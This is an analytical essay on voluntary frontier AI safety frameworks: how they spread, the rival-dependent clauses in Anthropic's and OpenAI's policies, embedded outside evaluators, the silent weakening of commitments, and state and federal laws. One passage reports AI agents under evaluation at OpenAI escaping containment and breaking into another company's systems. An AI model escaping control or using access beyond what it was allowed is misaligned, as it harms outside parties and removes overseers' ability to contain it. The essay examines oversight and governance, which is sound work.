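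Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, were more hopeful. They studied aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies have been key to improving safety, and argued that voluntary initiatives could make similar use of AI developers' expertise. The obvious candidate for such a body is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, according to an article in Lawfare, but it has no legal authority and cannot make anyone join. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) described the Forum as "a very long way" from being equivalent to the nuclear industry's institute.

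The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, but that it could develop some of the mechanisms formal regulation would later need.

### Banks and AI developers compared

The history of the Equator Principles suggests several conditions that help a voluntary standard spread. AI developers meet some of them better than banks did and others much worse.

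| Condition | Project lenders | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 761 lead arrangers, though ten founders had about 30 per cent of the market | 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, and fewer at the frontier |
| Joint production | Banks share loans, so one bank's rules affect its partners | Each developer trains its own models |
| Cost of complying | Small, unless the bank has to turn down a deal | Small for testing, very large for a delayed or cancelled model |
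| Ready template | IFC's policies, already written and in use | An outline agreed in Seoul, which each developer fills in |
| Outside pressure | Campaigners, with bank branches to protest at | Mainly governments, researchers and the developers' own staff |
| Reach across countries | Wide, though the three largest project lenders of 2010 stayed out | Wide on paper, but METR lists no framework from a Chinese signatory |

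The difference in cost probably matters most. A hypothetical model that earns $300 million a month and costs $20 million to test would earn back the cost of testing in two days. If the tests revealed a problem that took three months to fix, the delay would cost $900 million, even if no customer moved to a rival. A bank that turned down a dam lost one fee, usually in a small part of its business, whereas a developer that cancels its best model may lose its place at the frontier and the investors who would have funded the next one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that the need for such resources pushes even a safety-minded company to behave like a profit maximiser.

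The frameworks partly fit the explanation that developers make costly promises less often. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for releasing models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The four without conditions for halting development (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had all accepted the Seoul promise to stop in the extreme case. But cost cannot be the only reason some promises are rarer, because only seven developers committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, which should cost far less than cancelling a model.

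Unlike the banks, which all signed the same text, each AI developer wrote its own. The Seoul commitments let companies set their own thresholds, and METR offers example drafts that it calls illustrative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the twelve resulting frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk and how often developers will test. Some include deleting a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while others include only a pause. Pistillo pointed out that such differences make it hard to compare developers. They also mean that a developer that finds the usual terms too demanding can write easier ones and still appear on the list.

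Outside pressure has mostly rewarded companies simply for having a framework. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a sceptical post on an online forum, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the early frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that grades developers, does assess their contents. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

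Governments largely played the role with AI companies that campaigners had played with banks. The White House and the Seoul hosts each asked a group of companies to make the same promises on the same day, so no company had to go first. This helps explain why the commitments spread between countries so quickly. The Seoul list includes companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China. According to Pistillo, 17 Chinese developers made separate commitments in 2024 to define baselines for risk and manage risks throughout development and use.

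The practice of publishing a safety framework will probably spread at least as easily as the Equator Principles did, because it requires little of developers, governments ask for it, and developers can adjust the terms to suit themselves. A promise to stop training a valuable model will probably spread much less easily, because each developer has good reason to wait until its rivals are bound too.

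### What could replace the syndicate

AI developers have no close equivalent of the banks that share a loan. Anthropic can train and sell a model regardless of what OpenAI does, and no shared project would stall if xAI dropped its safety framework.

AI developers share suppliers of computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent it out, and all have their own safety frameworks. Any of them could require customers who train large models to publish a framework, much as a lead arranger requires a mining company to meet IFC's standards. But cloud providers compete for a few very large customers, and a developer with its own data centres could ignore them. A cloud provider that also sells its own models would be setting terms for its rivals, which might raise antitrust concerns.

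*Beyond Training* (2026) considered a related group, the companies that run finished models for customers. If those companies regulated themselves, enforcement would depend on "reputation, contract, and bilateral pressure". Some methods of verifying their conduct would not work, because they need a trusted outsider to vouch for the result.

Business customers could also apply pressure. Many factories sought ISO 14001 certificates because foreign buyers wanted them, and a hospital or bank could likewise refuse to buy from a developer without a safety framework. But buyers mostly care about risks to themselves. A hospital will ask whether a model leaks patient records. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because it would bear only a tiny part of that harm.

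Insurers have a stronger reason to care about rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* started from the free rider problem, in which one careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation. If an accident would cost the developer responsible $2 billion and each of four rivals $1 billion in lost business, preventing it is worth $6 billion to the industry but only $2 billion to that developer. The developer will therefore refuse to pay $3 billion for a precaution. The paper proposed that insurers could become the central body that developers lack, by inspecting their customers and charging careless ones more. But developers can avoid that pressure by going without insurance, so the proposal relies on a government requiring them to buy it.

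Shared evaluators come closest to the role that lending partners played in spreading the Equator Principles. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single exercise in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that works with several developers can apply one method to all of them, and each developer can see that its rivals have accepted the same questions. But a lending partner could take its money elsewhere, whereas METR provides only a judgement, so a developer that dislikes its terms can still train and sell the model.

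### A tipping point among five firms

Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold would be about seven of the twenty Seoul signatories, the same number of firms that agreed to the White House commitments. If the group includes only the five developers that the Future of Life Institute mentioned as having fuller frameworks, two firms are enough to pass the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so by December 2023, before governments asked for frameworks in Seoul.

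With so few firms, a cascade is also hard to tell from a coincidence. Imagine that each of the five tosses a coin to decide whether to publish a framework this year. The coins can fall in 32 ways, and in six of them at least four developers publish. The chance of something that looks like a cascade is therefore

6 / 32 ≈ 19 per cent

even though nobody influenced anybody. If 100 firms tossed coins, the chance that at least 80 would publish is less than one in a billion. A burst of adoption among 100 firms needs an explanation, such as a shared deadline or pressure from peers. The same burst among five may not.

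One advantage of a small group is that five chief executives can find out directly what would persuade the others to join. However, each departure also matters more. The Equator Principles survived the loss of four large American banks, but if the most committed of five developers gave up its framework, the others would lose a fifth of the group and probably their best argument for staying.

### Developers whose absence would defeat the purpose

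The first third of firms to adopt a standard may not include the ones that matter most. A developer is critical if a safety standard would fail without it, and which AI developers are critical depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model will escape its developer's control, each developer that prevents this removes one source of danger, as each state that gave up its land mines did. But a terrorist who wants to use a model to make a weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so any developer able to supply it is critical.

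Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. Neither Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, nor its Chinese rival DeepSeek is among the twenty Seoul signatories. DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

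Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both hold back a model because it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If Moonshot reaches the same ability three months later and releases the weights, the leaders' restraint has delayed public access to it by three months. The delay could be valuable if defenders use it well, but it does not prevent the harm. For misuse of this kind, Moonshot and DeepSeek are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because without them the Seoul commitments could cover every American developer and still not achieve their purpose.

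Firms that stay outside a voluntary standard are a bigger problem for AI than they were for dams. A bank outside the Equator Principles can lend only a limited amount, but one open-weight model can supply everyone who downloads it. A developer outside the safety commitments can therefore be a serious problem even if its market share is small.

The delay for a particular danger could differ from Raschka's estimate, which is based on general benchmark scores. A model that is three months behind on those could be further behind in biology or hacking. The leading developers may also have stronger models that they have not released. Developers outside the Seoul commitments may still take care to limit risks. The best American open-weight model, about six months behind by Raschka's estimate, comes from Amazon, which has a framework, so open release is not limited to holdouts.

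A firm can also be critical because others look to it, as other states looked to South Africa on the land-mine ban. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* similarly argued that Glasswing, an industry initiative led by Anthropic, would look like "an Anthropic-led club rather than an industry standard" as long as OpenAI stayed outside. OpenAI's absence would hurt a standard both because it has some of the strongest models and because other developers notice what it does.

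### Embedded evaluators as a test of imitation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices and report incidents. He said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and criticises Amodei's proposal.

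On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

OpenAI's arrangement was narrower than the one Altman had promised. Each group studies an agreed subject and gets the access it needs for that subject. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research placing six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz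 welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

The exchange in September fits the view that standards spread as norms do. A prominent company set an example and asked its peers to follow, and a rival's chief executive agreed within two weeks, though no law required it. The economic view can explain it too, since Anthropic had taken on a burden and would naturally want its rivals to share it, as ABN Amro did in 2002. OpenAI's actions in November fit the sceptics' view better, because the company could say it had embedded evaluators while giving them less access than its chief executive had promised.

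This does not show that OpenAI acted because Anthropic had. Both companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI presented its programme as keeping that pledge and, as Mowshowitz noted, did not mention Altman's promise. Both companies may therefore have been responding to the same government. OpenAI had also used outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, so it might eventually have taken this step anyway.

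The practice that OpenAI partly copied has limits. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Before the work began, Gyges had argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before it had an agreement with OpenAI, that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight. If other developers now embed evaluators, it will be hard to judge how far the practice has spread without knowing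 the terms of each arrangement.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

The signatories look like norm entrepreneurs, because they tried to persuade others of what a responsible industry should do. They did this in public and alongside employees of rival firms, whereas the sustainability specialists in Haack and colleagues' study mostly pressed for change inside their own banks. AI employees may also have more power over their employers than those specialists did, because skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor. On the economic view, a safety commitment is more valuable to a developer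 if it helps to keep such employees, as some banks hoped the Equator Principles would.

But the employees took their request to the government. If they had expected their employers to slow down voluntarily, they would more naturally have written to their chief executives. In this respect the letter supports the sceptics, who think competitors need a higher authority to enforce an agreement. It also fits the economic view that a developer might be glad to slow down if its rivals had to as well.

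The number of signatures is weak evidence that a norm is spreading among firms. An employee's signature does not commit their company to anything, and 1,100 people could hold a view that their managers reject. The total also cannot show whether people signed because colleagues had signed or because they already agreed. Applying Granovetter's model would require knowing the order in which they signed and how many colleagues each was waiting for. Less than seven weeks after the letter, Amodei and Altman both publicly supported outside evaluators as a step towards pacing AI development. The letter may have made that easier for them, but both had a competitor to worry about before any of their employees signed.

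## What would make frontier AI safety commitments bind

Outsiders rarely see what an AI developer does when its safety framework would require it to hold back a valuable model. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what developers disclose, what they promise in their frameworks and how those promises change.

### Scoring developers on their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed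 only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but this may be because careful firms are more likely to join it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security but not disclosed it, since details could help a thief and only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that the promise fitted some signatories badly because they mostly do not develop models. The study measured disclosure better than conduct, and it could not show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

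*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best developer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The benchmark is demanding, and SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

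A framework's strength doesn't show whether the developer will follow it. Stelling and colleagues gave the example of xAI, which had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber attacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

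Such rewriting is common. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to 48 per cent. Some of the additions dealt with new dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions sections on harmful manipulation and misaligned models that developers added in 2025. These counts give every change equal weight, so dropping a promise to stop training counts the same as adding a promise to write a report.

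Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision, such as its changelog, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64 per cent of material changes, they would not, though in slightly over half of those cases the account mentioned the general subject. Developers failed to identify 70 per cent of the commitments they had weakened, but only 52 per cent of those they had strengthened. Zhu thought this pattern fitted decoupling but made no claim about anyone's intent. Claude models, made by one of the developers under study, did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

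*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can comply with every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because each release that goes well makes the next risk look normal. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, which later crashed twice. AI developers likewise define, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

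OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' ranking and second in Stelling and colleagues'. In July 2026, according to Barkett and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Neither score was designed to detect whether managers ignored such warnings. One incident does not make the scores worthless, though, and OpenAI published a report on it, which a more secretive developer might not have done.

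### Promises that depend on rivals

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required safeguards for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. However, the policy said that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures.

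Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, was still listed as the current version on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says about the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

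- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay until it can.
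- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The list omits a careless competitor that is close behind or already ahead, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover.

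The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if a rival releases a highly dangerous system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The case for such clauses starts from a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on, Anthropic argues in its policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its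 writer's personal views on the update, says that earlier versions had always let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On that account, the new text only made the condition explicit. A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to take care, because a developer loses less by slowing down if its competitor has promised to do the same.

The case against is that the company judges for itself whether the condition holds. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it was not in the lead. This overlooks the promise to match careful competitors, but that promise is hard to trigger. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models and is 90 per cent sure that each has adequate safeguards. If its doubts about them are independent, its confidence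 in all four is only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

which is hardly strong evidence. Doubt therefore releases Anthropic from the promise, and the policy admits that in many cases the company will lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises nobody would follow, but worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip together. If each developer may lower its standards to just above those of the least careful one, a single careless developer can lower the standards of all the others.

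Anthropic's policy has some protection against the abuse of comparisons with rivals. When such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and uses the comparison to justify going ahead, the report must also explain the comparison.

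Anthropic has also acted alone since the rewrite. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A conditional policy evidently does not prevent a company from holding back on its own. But Anthropic can end the pause when it likes, and a pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

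The clauses would support cooperation better if someone other than the developer could verify what its rivals were doing. If outside evaluators raised Anthropic's confidence in each of the four competitors from 90 to 99 per cent, Anthropic could be about 96 per cent sure of all four, and could much less easily say that the condition had not been met.

### Who may check, publish and redact

The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that outside checks achieve little when they cover only procedures. Anthropic promises that roughly once a year a third party will review whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy, but under the policy this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

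The policy's review of risk reports goes further. Outside experts receive an almost complete report and publish their opinion of its reasoning, including whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

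Anthropic has to commission this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, its board or the Trust decide whether a report meets that description. As safeguards, at least 200 employees see the full text and can object, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time.

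The evaluators who now work inside the companies have different terms. Anthropic said in October that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions, and that its other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI may redact confidential information from its evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication. METR has published conclusions without most of the evidence it found most informative, which shows how much a right to redact can matter. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, much as shareholders trust an auditor's opinion without seeing the accounts. Unlike a financial auditor, METR has no established standard for what evidence is sufficient.

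Barkett and colleagues wanted evaluators to have access without needing the developer's cooperation and to take no money from the organisations they evaluate. Their model was the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of both the industry and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. No voluntary arrangement can provide all of this, because the developer can decline to invite an evaluator back.

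Developers also assess themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its public goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards on biological weapons, and compared the results with what outside participants had found in return for cash rewards. The goal was specific enough for a reader to understand what success meant, but Anthropic both set it and judged the result. The company also calls such goals "not hard commitments".

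### Penalties and contracts

Like the Seoul commitments, the latest American agreement contains no penalties. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

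Without legal penalties, competition for staff and customers may put some pressure on companies to keep their commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has reason to favor a method his own company uses. It works best for practices that recruits can see. A researcher weighing job offers can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but will struggle to find out whether its managers act on them.

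Under the Equator Principles, a loan covenant requires the borrower to keep the promise the bank has made. Contracts do much less to support AI commitments. Anthropic's policy has a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but this only checks Anthropic's own deals. An equivalent of a covenant would require a cloud company or large customer to keep specified safeguards running or lose access to the model. That could work for a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but it would hardly work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot cut off access.

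### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws about frontier frameworks, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act.

| Rule | Applies | Main duties | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Publish a framework, report safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | 15 days to report an incident, 30 days to publish and justify a material change to the framework |
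| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents | 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Audits every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | To developers that sign it | Keep a framework that meets set criteria, explain how and why it changes | Reassessment at least every 12 months, updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

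In California, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues noted that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

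These fines are small compared with the money at stake. A model that brings in $300 million a month earns $1 million in about two and a half hours. A company that considered only the fine would pay it rather than delay a release. The laws may still have some effect, because several violations could bring several fines, and an official finding that a company broke its own safety policy could drive away customers and investors.

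The three state laws require developers to publish a framework, but not to meet a fixed level of safety. Suppose one developer promises an independent test before every release, and another says it may consider such tests as appropriate. If both release a model without a test, a law that punishes broken promises can fine only the first, so the legally safest response may be to promise less.

Zhu's figures are early evidence on whether this has happened. In framework revisions completed before California's law took effect, 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 per cent in those completed afterwards. The share of material changes that developers did not identify in their own accounts rose from 60 to 67 per cent. With three revisions before and five after, neither difference means much, but the figures do suggest that a duty to justify changes did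 not make them noticeably easier to see.

Zhu proposed making developers list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing every edit would also satisfy this requirement. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its policy, but not for the February 2026 rewrite. Zhu found 86 material changes in that rewrite, 58 of which Anthropic did not identify in its account.

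The EU's Code goes a little further than the state laws because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Pistillo quoted an early draft that asked signatories, where possible, to define levels of risk on "a fixed and comparable scale". A shared scale would let outsiders compare developers, although developers could still choose different limits on it. The Illinois audits raise a similar question, because an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework will pass a developer that promised very little.

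### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still a proposal when AGORA archived a copy in July 2026.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

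The federal proposals differ in how much they would require before a model causes harm. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a regulator would decide what was safe enough. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

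Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's November essay set out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace the whole frontier. Such a law would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, which would remove most of the reason for conditional clauses, at least among developers the law could reach.

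### Whether voluntary frameworks led to law or delayed it

California's legislators wrote in SB 53, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that major developers had already made voluntary safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of the developers reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory. GovAI regards the early frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

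The timing supports this account. California's law took effect 28 months after Anthropic published the first framework, so legislators could copy a kind of document that companies had already produced, much as the banks borrowed IFC's policies.

The evidence that voluntary promises delay law comes mostly from Washington. Three years after the first White House commitments, the federal government responded to a series of safety failures with another voluntary agreement. The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented the 2026 accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The government's choice of another voluntary agreement would fit Maxwell and colleagues' model of how firms forestall a law. But the accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", and members of Congress kept producing bills after the companies signed it.

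Nobody can know what Congress would have done if no developer had published a framework, since many other things can hold up a federal law, including fear of losing ground to China. There is better evidence that the frameworks shaped the laws that did pass. California's law requires roughly what leading developers were already doing and lets each company choose its own level of safety. The frameworks may therefore have hastened a legal duty to publish them, while making a fixed safety standard seem less urgent.

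### If the politics turned

AI commitments have already been through one change of government. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues noted that the companies' 2023 promises to the White House were never undone. Their scores don't measure whether the companies kept those promises after the change, because their evidence ends on 31 December 2024.

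The commitments would face a harsher test if politicians accused developers of conspiring to hold back American AI, similar to what happened to the banks. A developer whose framework rested only on its own promise could withdraw it the same day. The White House accord would be even more vulnerable, because the president who requested it could also ask companies to abandon it.

California's law would require a developer to keep a framework in place and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it would not stop the developer from replacing a strict framework with a lax one. A requirement for approval before release, as in Schiff's bill, would hold until legislators repealed it or officials began approving everything. Legislation would also help companies answer accusations of collusion, because companies that obey the same statute have not conspired.

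Congress can override state laws, and the leaked Anthropic draft shows that even a developer that wants regulation may propose that it do so. American politicians could not repeal the EU's AI Act, and a developer that withdrew from the Code of Practice would still have to show that it complied with the Act in some other way if it wanted to sell in Europe.

When safety commitments contain clauses that depend on what rivals do, threatening one company could weaken the commitments of others. If political pressure led xAI to drop the safeguards on a highly capable model, Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors were careful, so its promise to match them would lapse. A law that kept xAI's safeguards in place would also protect Anthropic's promise.
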